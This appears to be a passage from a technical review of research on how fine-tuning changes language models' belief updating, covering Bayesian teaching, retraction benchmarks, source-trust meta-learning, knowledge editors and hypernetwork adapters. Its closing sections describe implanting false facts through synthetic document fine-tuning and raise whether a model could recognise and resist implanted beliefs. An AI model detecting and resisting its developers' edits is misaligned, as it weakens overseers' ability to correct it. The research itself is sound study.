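| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 86% (+2) | 78% (+9) | Largest |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 86% (+3) | 82% (+10) | Present |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 80% (+7) | 74% (+6) | Near chance |

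Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching makes a model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. They judge that the Bayes-trained model acts like a Bayesian and represents the right beliefs, but only partly meets the requirements that it act on those beliefs and turn them into choices correctly. The oracle-trained model meets the requirements for behaviour and representation less well, and fails the other two. They attribute most of the remaining difference between the Bayes-trained model and the Assistant to the model's beliefs rather than to how it uses them.

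That last claim depends on the probes. If Gemma's beliefs are more accurate than the version a linear probe can extract, the calculator's input is degraded, and Gemma may be losing more than 2 points by not using its beliefs fully. The researchers accept that noisy decoding could explain part of the shortfall.

They also say that the advantage of Bayesian teaching holds across all three base models. This is true of behaviour and of how clearly the beliefs can be read, but Qwen does not fit the rest of the account, because injected beliefs had almost no effect on it and the calculator helped it about equally after either kind of training. Nobody has tested whether larger models resemble Gemma or Qwen in this respect. All the evidence comes from one highly structured task, in which the user's preferences never change and each feature contributes separately to the score.

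The Qwen results do settle one earlier question, because they show that the Bayes-trained model's activations contained information about the user's preferences that its answers did not convey. When Qiu and colleagues asked the model about those preferences, its answers were almost useless for choosing flights, but the calculator, working from the same model's activations, agreed with the Assistant 80% of the time.

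### Better decisions without better reported beliefs

The flight data specified which flight to recommend, but not what to believe about a user. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding decisions had a different effect on what models reported. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to imitate supplied answers, so the results bear only indirectly on it.

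Their tasks were yes-or-no decisions with stated costs, and they knew the true probability p* in every case. For each case they asked the model for a probability p̂ and for an action. Regret is the extra loss that a model can expect from its action compared with the best one, and it has two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the regret from taking the action that would be best if p̂ were correct. The optimisation residual is the further loss or gain from the action the model actually takes.

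Suppose a false hail warning carries a loss of 3, a missed storm carries a loss of 7, and the true probability of hail is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 with a warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 without one. A model that reports a probability of 0.2 should not issue a warning by its own estimate, so its belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0. If it issues one anyway, it makes the right decision, but not because of its reported belief, so the optimisation residual is −1.0 and the total regret is zero.

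Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in four ways, rewarding it for accurate probabilities, for good decisions, for each of these on separate examples, or for stating an accurate probability and then choosing an action that fitted it. The evidence was a table of 300 past cases, a description of the weather, or a doctor's notes on a patient. The next table shows the change in regret on the two text-based tasks, as a share of the largest possible regret. Negative numbers are improvements. For the first three columns of figures, they asked for the probability and the action in separate conversations.

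| Task | What training rewarded | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret | Total regret when the model stated its belief first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hail warnings | Beliefs | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Hail warnings | Decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Hail warnings | Both, on separate examples | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Hail warnings | Beliefs, then matching actions | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 | −0.122 |
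| Clinical notes | Beliefs | −0.079 | +0.054 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| Clinical notes | Decisions | −0.035 | −0.145 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
| Clinical notes | Both, on separate examples | −0.069 | −0.084 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| Clinical notes | Beliefs, then matching actions | −0.076 | +0.034 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

Rewarding decisions greatly improved decisions but did little for reported beliefs. Rewarding beliefs mostly improved reported beliefs rather than decisions, unless the model stated its belief just before deciding. The difference was even clearer for Llama 3.1 on hail warnings, where rewarding decisions reduced total regret by 0.126 but belief loss by only 0.002. Qwen was an exception on the table of past cases, where rewarding beliefs reduced total regret by 0.031 and rewarding decisions by only 0.015.

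Sun and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded only for decisions may learn a shortcut from the evidence to the action, without forming a belief. Another of their results makes a very simple shortcut less likely. They gave the models clinical decisions with a new option to defer, which is best when the probability is neither high nor low. The Qwen model trained on decisions was not trained with this option, yet its total regret was 0.123 lower than the untrained model's, while its belief loss was only 0.013 lower. To defer at the right times, a model needs something like a graded estimate of the probability, even if it does not report that estimate accurately.

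Sun and colleagues did not use probes, and they note that a reported probability may differ from what a model represents internally. This caveat matters more for small models like these, since Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities measure belief especially well in highly capable models. The training results are therefore compatible with the flight experiments. In both, training on decisions may have improved an internal estimate that the model stated poorly. Probing the decision-trained models would show whether that estimate improved.

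Stronger models that reason before answering show this problem much less. In the same study, GPT-5.5 chose the action implied by its reported belief 98% of the time with moderate reasoning and 87% without any. When the researchers gave it the probability directly, it chose the matching action every time with reasoning, but still only 88% of the time without.

Training can also make a model act on its beliefs without improving them. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that search for a hidden answer, for instance by lifting cups to find an object. Before each move, the model listed the answers it still considered possible. Depending on the model and task, untrained models committed to an answer on 3 to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained several answers.

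Sin and colleagues calculated the exact posterior at every step and rewarded moves that made sense given that posterior. If the object could be under either of two cups, they penalized guessing heavily, even when the guess was right. The reward did not depend on the model's list. After training, the models guessed on only 0.1 to 2.2% of such turns. Their lists were not consistently more accurate than before, and lists with a single answer were often wrong.

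## Training a model to reconsider when evidence is withdrawn

The simulated users in the flight task never took back a choice, so the evidence about them only grew. In real life people do withdraw evidence, as when a witness admits to having lied. Anyone who relied on that evidence then has to work out what the rest of it supports, which is closer to contraction in the AGM theory than to Bayes' rule. In November 2026, Bumjin Park, Jiyu Lim and Jaesik Choi published a direct test of whether fine-tuning can teach language models to do this, *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*

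### One withdrawal, two right answers

Withdrawing a claim removes it without asserting the opposite. If E₀ is the original evidence and R is the part that the user withdraws, the model should answer from

E₁ = E₀ without R

and whatever follows from it. Sometimes this changes the answer, and sometimes the answer stands because something else supports it.

In SimplePriority, the simplest of the four datasets, the model must choose between three candidates. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose that A has priority and the scores are 9 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. The first answer should be A. If the user then withdraws the statement that A has priority, the answer should still be A, because A has the highest score. If the scores are instead 7 for A and 9 for B, the first answer should again be A, but it should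 change to B after the same withdrawal.

| What the model does after the withdrawal | A 9, B 7, C 5 | A 7, B 9, C 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first answer | A (right) | A (wrong) |
| Drops A and takes the best of the others | B (wrong) | B (right) |
| Compares all three scores | A (right) | B (right) |

The answer should change in half the cases and stay the same in the other half, so a model that always changes its answer, or never does, scores 50%. If the test contained only cases where the answer should change, a model that simply dropped A would appear to have reconsidered.

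Each test is a single conversation. The model answers from the full evidence, then the user withdraws part of it and repeats the question. The original evidence and the model's first answer stay in the prompt, so the model has to ignore text it can still read.

Park and colleagues adapted the other three datasets from existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model says where a person is after reading reports of people's movements. In FOLIO, it judges whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. ProofWriter uses invented facts and rules. For example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws the fact that Anne is blue, she must still be quiet because she is kind. If the user withdraws both facts about Anne, the correct answer is "Unknown" rather than "False".

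### Giving up the conclusion with its support

The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On SimplePriority, they answered the first question correctly almost every time. After evidence was withdrawn, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. The table gives average accuracy on all four datasets when the models answered directly and when they first wrote a brief reason.

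| Dataset | First question | Should stand: direct | Should stand: with a reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The 46.7% is an average over models that scored very differently. OLMo 3, with seven billion parameters, was right 0.2% of the time when the answer should stand and 98.9% when it should change. A model that always dropped the candidate would score almost the same. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 17% and 100%. But the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 98% and 100%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 scored 91% and 97%.

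Some of the written reasons show how the mistake happens. In one case, S had priority and scored 837, while X scored 774 and U scored 701. After the user withdrew S's priority, two Gemma 3 models correctly stated that they should now choose the highest score, then wrote that X had the highest score, at 774. They had apparently treated the withdrawal of S's priority as the withdrawal of S. (Park and colleagues picked this case because many models got it wrong, so it is not typical.)

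Having models write a reason before answering raised their average accuracy on SimplePriority from 46.7% to 74.5% in cases where the answer should stay the same. The smallest Gemma 3 model improved from 62% to 98% in these cases, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 43% when the answer should change.

The FOLIO and ProofWriter results are harder to interpret because the models often got the first question wrong too. Also, whenever the answer should change in these datasets, it changes to "Unknown". A model that outputs "Unknown" after any withdrawal would therefore do well when the answer should change and badly when it should stay the same, which is roughly the pattern on FOLIO.

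Explicit instructions helped only a little. Park and colleagues told the models, for example, to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep the previous answer if it was still supported. Averaged over five models and all four datasets, this raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stand and 1.9 when it should change. On SimplePriority, the gain was 8.6 points when the answer should stand, but a general request to be careful and accurate gave 7.0, so the specific advice added only 1.6 points.

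An added instruction could also correct one answer and make another wrong. In one FOLIO case, a premise was that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that they were not. With the instruction, the smallest Gemma 3 correctly answered "Unknown" when the user withdrew that premise. It also answered "Unknown" when the user withdrew only the premise that the Olympics are a sporting event, which was wrong because the Tokyo premise still contradicted the conclusion.

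### The opposite mistake in other tests

Several other tests of revision in a prompt found that language models too often keep conclusions they should revise, although these results might suggest that models give up their conclusions too easily. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark, Belief-R, which adds a premise after the model has drawn a conclusion. The benchmark measures accuracy separately for cases where the conclusion should change and cases where it should not. The overall score is the average of the two, so a model that never changes its conclusion can score no more than 50%.

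Later benchmarks also remove evidence. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) adds and removes facts and rules over several turns, and models often failed to stay consistent. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes one small change to the premises of a logic problem. When a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered the original problem correctly and the change required a new answer, it kept the old one 60% of the time. It failed every ProofWriter case in which the change removed the support for a conclusion. Dhanda tested this model on only 20 problems. Some of them added an irrelevant fact to check for unnecessary changes, and on those the model kept all its correct answers. But whenever support was removed, the correct answer was "Uncertain", so those cases could not show whether a model would wrongly give up a conclusion that still had other support.

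Park and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 model, and its mistakes seemed to depend on the material. On SimplePriority, it was right 29% of the time when the answer should stand and 100% of the time when it should change. On ProofWriter, it was right 49% of the time when the answer should stand and only 15% of the time when it should change. Some of those ProofWriter errors may not come from keeping the old answer, because some models answered "False" when a statement had merely lost its support.

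*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) compared models' accuracy on updates that supported their current answer with their accuracy on updates that defeated it, using conversations about invented objects. The models often failed to revise their answers after defeating updates. On problems involving general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 handled only 3.5% of defeating updates correctly. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of such updates as weakening the conclusion but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time, so recognising that evidence counts against a conclusion is not enough to make a model revise it.

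Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the gap between supporting and defeating updates in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, reducing it from 67 percentage points to 1. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a gap of 67 points.

*AGM-Bench*, presented at a 2026 workshop, tested seven leading models on repeated revisions. The models kept information that they should have retracted and also gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason did better on a single revision, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated. A model therefore has to learn which conclusions depend on which evidence, because making it more or less willing to change its answers would not fix both errors.

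### Fine-tuning on the right answers

Park and colleagues next fine-tuned five of their models with LoRA, training a separate set of added weights, called an adapter, for each dataset. Every training example was a full conversation that included the model's own first answer, right or wrong. They computed the loss only on the correct answer after the evidence was withdrawn, and this answer included no explanation. SimplePriority had 1,000 training examples, and each of the other datasets had 500. They trained for three passes over the data in batches of 16, which takes fewer than 200 gradient steps.

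Within each dataset, training raised average accuracy both when the answer should stand and when it should change. The gains ranged from 31.5 points on bAbI to 53.2 on ProofWriter when the answer should stand, and from 2.3 to 44.7 points when it should change. On SimplePriority, all five models ended at about 99% or better on both kinds of case, which they could not have done by always keeping or always changing their answers.

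To measure transfer, the researchers took the adapter trained on SimplePriority and tested it on the other three datasets without further training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for cases where the answer should stay the same. In the last three columns, the first figure is for an adapter trained on that column's dataset and the second is for the SimplePriority adapter.

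| Model | SimplePriority | FOLIO | ProofWriter | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | +70.2 | +36.4 / +4.6 | +41.4 / +2.6 | +26.2 / +3.6 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | +82.7 | +30.2 / +4.8 | +38.8 / +0.2 | +11.2 / +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | +37.3 | +21.8 / +23.4 | +70.6 / +7.8 | +45.2 / +16.8 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | +24.7 | +51.6 / +8.0 | +67.2 / +1.4 | +5.8 / +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | +7.7 | +40.6 / −10.8 | +48.0 / −1.8 | +69.2 / +5.6 |
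| Average | +44.5 | +36.1 / +6.0 | +53.2 / +2.0 | +31.5 / +5.8 |

The average gains from transfer were only 2.0 to 6.0 points, and much of that came from the smallest Gemma 3 model. Without it, the averages would be about 1.7 points on FOLIO, 0.6 on ProofWriter and 3.1 on bAbI. Larger gains on SimplePriority did not lead to more transfer. The larger Qwen3 model improved the most on SimplePriority but gained less than 5 points on each of the other datasets.

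Part of the small Gemma's gain on FOLIO probably came from saying "Unknown" less often, since its accuracy rose by 23.4 points when the answer should stand but fell by 12.4 when it should change. On bAbI, its accuracy rose in both cases, by 16.8 and 24.2 points respectively, which is the best sign of transfer in the experiment. When the answer should change, the SimplePriority adapter lowered the average accuracy of all five models by 3.6 points on FOLIO but raised it by 2.6 on ProofWriter and 5.1 on bAbI.

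Differences of a few points on FOLIO may mean little. The researchers made its 500 pairs of test cases from only 24 original problems, by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions. A model that struggles with one of those problems will probably fail on many of its variants.

Training one adapter on the four datasets one after another improved performance across them, though some earlier gains faded unless the researchers kept mixing in old examples. A single adapter can therefore handle several kinds of withdrawal, but this is not evidence of transfer, because the models were trained on every kind.

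Bayesian teaching on flights transferred much better to hotels and shopping, where the model still had to infer a user's preferences from their choices. SimplePriority and ProofWriter share little except that someone withdraws a statement in both. That similarity should have been enough to produce larger gains if the training had taught a general way of reconsidering.

### What the adapters may have learned

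The weak transfer could be due to a regularity in SimplePriority. The user always withdraws only the statement about priority, so the correct final answer is always the candidate with the highest score. A model can learn to name the highest scorer after any withdrawal, without checking what the user withdrew or whether the first answer depended on it. That rule doesn't help the model work out whether Anne is quiet.

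The dataset lacks a simple variation that would test this, in which the user withdraws C's score but leaves A's priority in place. The answer should then remain A even if B has the highest score, but a model that had learned only to name the highest scorer would switch to B. The dataset does rule out plain memorisation, because the scores range from 1 to 999 and no set of three scores appears in both the training and the test data.

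Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, found a similar weakness in their own benchmark, which asks models to repair theories by adding exceptions. Simple programs solved all 336 test problems, and the scoring of the revision problems accepted exceptions that were too narrow. For example, if a penguin contradicts the rule that birds fly, an exception for that one penguin removes the contradiction but leaves the theory wrong about every other penguin. Cooper and colleagues are developing problems in which the exception must cover all penguins but no other birds. They have not yet trained models on correct revisions, but plan to do so and test them on new families of problems.

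To look for signs of reconsideration, Park and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, to the original evidence, the model's first answer, or both. In untrained models, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy on SimplePriority by 12.3 points when the answer should stand, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9 points. The other datasets showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of blocking. These comparisons are rough because the blocked and unblocked runs used separately generated first answers.

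A more careful comparison used the same conversations before and after fine-tuning and blocked up to four tokens at several places in the prompt. Blocking generally affected the fine-tuned models less. On bAbI, for example, in cases where the answer should stand, blocking both the evidence and the first answer lowered accuracy by 13.8 points before fine-tuning and 4.8 points after.

This could mean that the fine-tuned models rely less on the evidence and more on regularities in the task, or that the evidence still affects the answer indirectly. The withdrawal message comes after the scores, so the internal representations of its words may already contain information about the scores, which the last token can still use. On SimplePriority, the information must reach the answer by some indirect route, because no model could pick the highest of three random scores 99% of the time without it.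 On FOLIO, where blocking made little difference before or after training, the results don't show which explanation is correct.

Even a large effect would not have shown that a model reconsiders, because a model that drops A and picks the best remaining candidate also needs to read the scores. Park and colleagues therefore leave open whether fine-tuning taught a general ability to reassess evidence or a separate response pattern for each task. The weak transfer makes separate patterns more likely, at least for the adapter trained on SimplePriority.

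A related experiment shows more clearly what fine-tuning changes inside a model. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied whether models take back their own wrong answers, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. The study used only errors that the model could recognise when asked separately, for instance by giving the person's correct birthplace. Even so, three models with seven or eight billion parameters took back at most about a quarter of these answers.

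A probe trained on unrelated questions could predict which answers a model would take back, based on whether the model seemed to believe the answer at that moment. Changing the models' activations to reduce this belief made them take back more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning mainly made this internal belief more accurate, and the belief still controlled whether a model took back an answer.

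Park and colleagues made no comparable measurement of belief. Their task also requires more of the model. In Yang and Jia's experiment, the evidence never changes, and the model needs only a more accurate belief about the answer. When evidence is withdrawn, the model must also take account of what its belief was based on.

### Training on a wider range of revisions

Training one adapter on one simple task is a weak test of whether revision can transfer. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) used twelve kinds of task about rules with exceptions and arguments that defeat one another. In one, the model has to say which conclusions change after an update. A program checks every answer. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with LoRA, but by reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning.

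On new problems from the same generator, the model's success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It had learned more than a list of answers, since it also improved by about 30 percentage points on combinations of task and difficulty absent from training, and by 32 points on problems from levels beyond those in training. Most of the improvement was on tasks that required changing a set of rules to produce a requested result, where success rose from 24% to 80%. On tasks that required analysing a given set of rules, it rose only from 16% to 27%.

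Very little of this carried over to other tests of revisable reasoning. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points on three of them, two of which the model had already nearly mastered. On Belief-R, where it had much more room to improve, it scored 49.9% before training and 49.6% after. Deveci and colleagues report that the model almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training. The result comes from one training run of one small model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger model, solved 82% of the researchers' main set of problems without any of this training.

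## Training that changes how a model takes in later facts

Fine-tuning can change how a language model responds to later training on a new fact, much as someone who has caught a newspaper making several mistakes will probably learn less from its next article. This can happen unintentionally, but researchers have also tried to cause it, either by training a separate network to edit the model or by training a model to accept any fact that appears in a certain part of its prompt.

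### Definitions from a good and a bad source

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases made of random letters. Some training examples were definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning xyz is Cleopatra. The first word is a tag that stands for the definition's source. It was also a random string, so the model could not know anything about it beforehand. Other examples were questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

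Definitions of 1,000 people had the first of two tags and were always right, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of her. Definitions of another 1,000 people had the second tag and were always wrong. For example, abc might be defined as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. Each definition and each question was a separate training example, so to use a definition, the model had to store it in one training step and apply it to a question in another.

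In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of 640 new people, half with each tag. All these definitions were correct, and this stage contained no questions. Nothing in the loss favoured one tag over the other, and the model learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well. But it then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training produced it.

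This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model learns, and the change partly resembles how a reasonable person treats sources. The researchers also tried tags that were only partly reliable. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model did not rely on them and used the definitions that fitted the answers. When each tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on the fit. It made more use of wrong definitions with the good tag than of right definitions with the bad one. Yet the training data included five answers about each of these aliases, and answers that contradict a definition should count for more than the general record of its source.

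The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct questions, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. One would expect the opposite if the model had learned to rely more on definitions with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues had no explanation. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag.

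The effect appeared in several families of language model, starting at about one billion parameters. It also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in a network that classifies images. It depended on word order, and the name usually had to come last in the definition. All the data were artificial. The model had no earlier beliefs about xyz, so the experiment shows a model learning more from one source than from another but does not show it giving up an old belief.

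### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation concerns gradients. For a small training step on a definition, the effect on a related question is approximately

change in the question's loss ≈ −η × (definition's gradient · question's gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that teaches the definition also improves the answer. If they are unrelated, the model can learn the definition word for word and answer no better than before.

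Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage had apparently changed the weights so that learning from definitions with that tag would carry over to questions. They suggest this happens because training in small batches tends to favour weights for which the gradients of different examples agree. Agreement between a wrong definition and its questions would push the model towards wrong answers, so it should develop mainly for the reliable tag. Consistent with this explanation, the effect shrank as the batches grew and almost disappeared when a batch contained nearly the whole dataset. But the model also answered worse in general with large batches, so this test is not conclusive.

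The other explanation is that the model may store definitions with both tags, but in different ways, and learn to look up only the reliable kind when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to detect, while the model was answering a question about an alias, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probe failed even though the model was treating the two kinds of definition differently, so the model probably doesn't check the tag when it answers. The researchers think a narrower version is still plausible, in which the model searches only the place where it stores reliable definitions and retrieves noise if the definition isn't there. Both explanations could be true, since the first is about why training produces the effect and the second is about how the weights store it.

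A simpler explanation is that the tags come to mean "is" and "is not". The researchers tested this by using those words as tags and skipping the first stage. The model did better on the "is" statements when asked directly for names, but not when asked about a person's country or other attributes. So using words with those meanings did not reproduce the whole effect.

### What later work adds about trust

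*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats implicit meta-learning as inference to an explanation. On this account, the model infers how reliable each source is, because that would explain why some statements fit the rest of the training data and others don't. This account describes the result well but does not test whether the model makes such an inference.

A model may also keep its learned level of trust in a source after the source's reliability changes. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained small transformers on prediction problems whose prompts could include a description of the rule to use. In training, each network saw descriptions with a fixed reliability of 90%, 99% or 100%. When the test descriptions were equally reliable, the networks gave them close to the ideal weight. When the reliability changed, the networks still used roughly the weight they had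 learned. If the prompt contained only a description, they could hardly have adjusted, because nothing in it showed that the reliability had changed. A model that had learned to trust the "qwerty" tag would presumably face the same problem if that source started making mistakes.

These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that attributing synthetic documents to well-known institutions made no clear difference to what a model came to believe. The artificial tags may have had more effect because they predicted accuracy perfectly across a thousand people, while an institution's name in real text is a much weaker guide. It may also be that a small difference in trust matters little when 40,000 documents repeat the same claim. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation. The evidence so far suggests that models can learn which sources to use, but that the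 usual signs of a good source have little effect on training.

A model might record when it learned a fact, as well as where the fact came from. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets in turn, each about different people under random aliases. A linear probe distinguished aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases absent from the probe's training data. After 30 more training passes over all the data mixed together, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also fine-tuned a model trained on two datasets to name the one in which an alias had appeared, and it was right about 80% of the time.

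A model revising its beliefs could use this information, because when the world has changed, the newer of two conflicting facts is usually right. But the experiment did not include conflicting facts, and Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger do not claim that models use the information in ordinary answers. They also ask whether a capable model could use it to recognise and resist an implanted belief.

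### Editors trained on the consequences of an edit

Standard training never scores a gradient step by its effect on other facts, which is one reason to doubt that such steps will revise a model's beliefs. A trained editor gets exactly this kind of score. It is a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes the gradient for a new fact and turns it into a better change to the weights:

edited weights = old weights + editor(gradient for the new fact)

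MEND, an editor from 2021, learned to do this from many practice edits. In each one, it changed the language model, and its training program then measured the result:

editor's loss = 0.1 × [−log p(answer | reworded question)] + change in answers to an unrelated question

with the probability taken from the edited model. The program then adjusted the editor so that its next edits would score better. MEND was therefore trained for generality and locality, but nothing in its loss mentioned the consequences of a fact.

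Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the reworded question with questions about consequences. If the new fact is that Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK, one such question asks in which year the prime minister was born. For P questions qᵢ with answers aᵢ, the first part of the loss becomes

−(1/P) × [log p(a₁ | q₁) + … + log p(aₚ | qₚ)]

The editor needs these questions only during training. Afterwards, it receives a new fact and has to make the edit without seeing any of the consequences. Training a model on consequences that another model has worked out in advance, by contrast, requires a list of them for each new fact.

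Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on RippleEdits, the benchmark with the example of Prince's new sibling, and scored questions separately depending on whether the edit contained the answer. When it did not, an unedited Llama model with one billion parameters got 9.2% right. PropMEND raised this to 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. The best earlier editing method reached 12.7%, MEND 8.2%, and ordinary training of all the weights 7.8%, although ordinary training did as well as PropMEND when the edit contained the answer. The scores are low partly because such a small model often didn't know the other fact that a question required.

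### How far the spreading reaches

Liu and colleagues then built a test from facts the model did know. Each item is a short story about an invented person or company. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model should then be able to name the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The stories drew on 189 real countries, people, languages and other entities, and the questions on 38 relations such as "currency" and "capital". They kept some entities and relations out of the editor's training. The table shows the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about consequences.

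| Method | Entities and relations from training | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary training on the story | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEND | 12.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| Larger PropMEND with more training stories | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Story in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

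The first column shows that a single edit to a model's weights can extend a new fact to its consequences almost perfectly. Every story in the test was new, so the editor had not memorised the answers.

The "both new" column shows how narrow the skill is. The larger editor had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it was editing, and learned from 30,000 stories instead of 4,000. This almost eliminated errors on familiar material but added only 0.1 points when both the entities and the relations were new. The editor seems to have learned to connect particular kinds of fact, such as a birthplace and a currency. If it had learned a general way to infer a fact's consequences, the extra training should have helped with new material too. However, the added stories used the same entities and relations as before, so the experiment does not show what training on a much wider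 range of relations would achieve.

Another comparison confirms that PropMEND spreads facts to their consequences only because its training rewarded this. When Liu and colleagues trained a version on reworded questions instead of consequences, it scored 10.6% on familiar material, compared with 56.7% for the original. PropMEND's edits with unfamiliar entities and relations also did some damage, lowering the model's accuracy on simple questions about the real entities from 91.1% to 85.8%. The stories were about invented people, so the model had no old belief about Adam Jacobson to give up. The researchers also tested only one edit at a time.

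Other descendants of MEND are designed to handle many edits. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), MALMEN can make thousands of edits in one batch. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train its editor on long sequences of edits, so that later edits do less harm to earlier ones.

### Training a model to learn as if it were reading

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, changed the language model itself instead of adding an editor. They looked for starting weights from which a single ordinary gradient step on a text would have the same effect as putting that text in the prompt:

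p(answer | question) after one step on the text ≈ p(answer | text, question) before the step

The training target was the original model's own answers when it had the text in its prompt, so nobody had to supply correct answers. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the method improved accuracy on reversed facts, though they remained harder than facts in the trained direction. In a version that used known correct answers as the target, one step on a short passage gave 47.3% accuracy on questions about it before this preparation and 58.6% after. With the passage in the prompt, accuracy was 87.7%. A version in which the step changed only a LoRA adapter reached 72.0%. The starting weights therefore strongly affect what a gradient step can teach, which weakens general claims about what such steps can't do.

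Newer editors produce a LoRA adapter directly from a text, without computing a gradient. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) does this in less than a second. Its hypernetwork learned from millions of texts with ten questions each, and the paper suggests that it learned to approximate the effect of training on many more questions per text. Training separately on each text with 100 questions takes more than ten minutes.

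Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested what happens when such an adapter conflicts with the prompt and with the model's original answer. They used SHINE, a similar system built on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 3,268 questions that the original model answered correctly. For each question, they put one false answer in the adapter and a different false answer in the prompt. The model gave the prompt's answer 57% of the time, the adapter's 27%, and its original, correct answer 9%. It kept the original answer more often when it had been very confident in it, as it should.

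The researchers then swapped the two false statements. In 71% of the cases where the model had followed the prompt, it followed the prompt again, giving the other false answer. It stuck with the same statement in only 22%. Where a statement appeared therefore mattered more than its content. Preferring the prompt is not irrational in itself, since a user may have good reason to supply a correction. The model also failed to combine facts reliably when a question needed one from its original weights, one from the adapter and one from the prompt.

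### One model that accepts any fact in a tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) needs a separate training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid these separate runs with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a single model to treat any fact inside a special system-prompt tag as something it already knew. A language model wrote about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, and other models wrote documents that assumed each fact was true. Each training example started with a fact in the tag and continued with one of its documents. The loss covered only the document.

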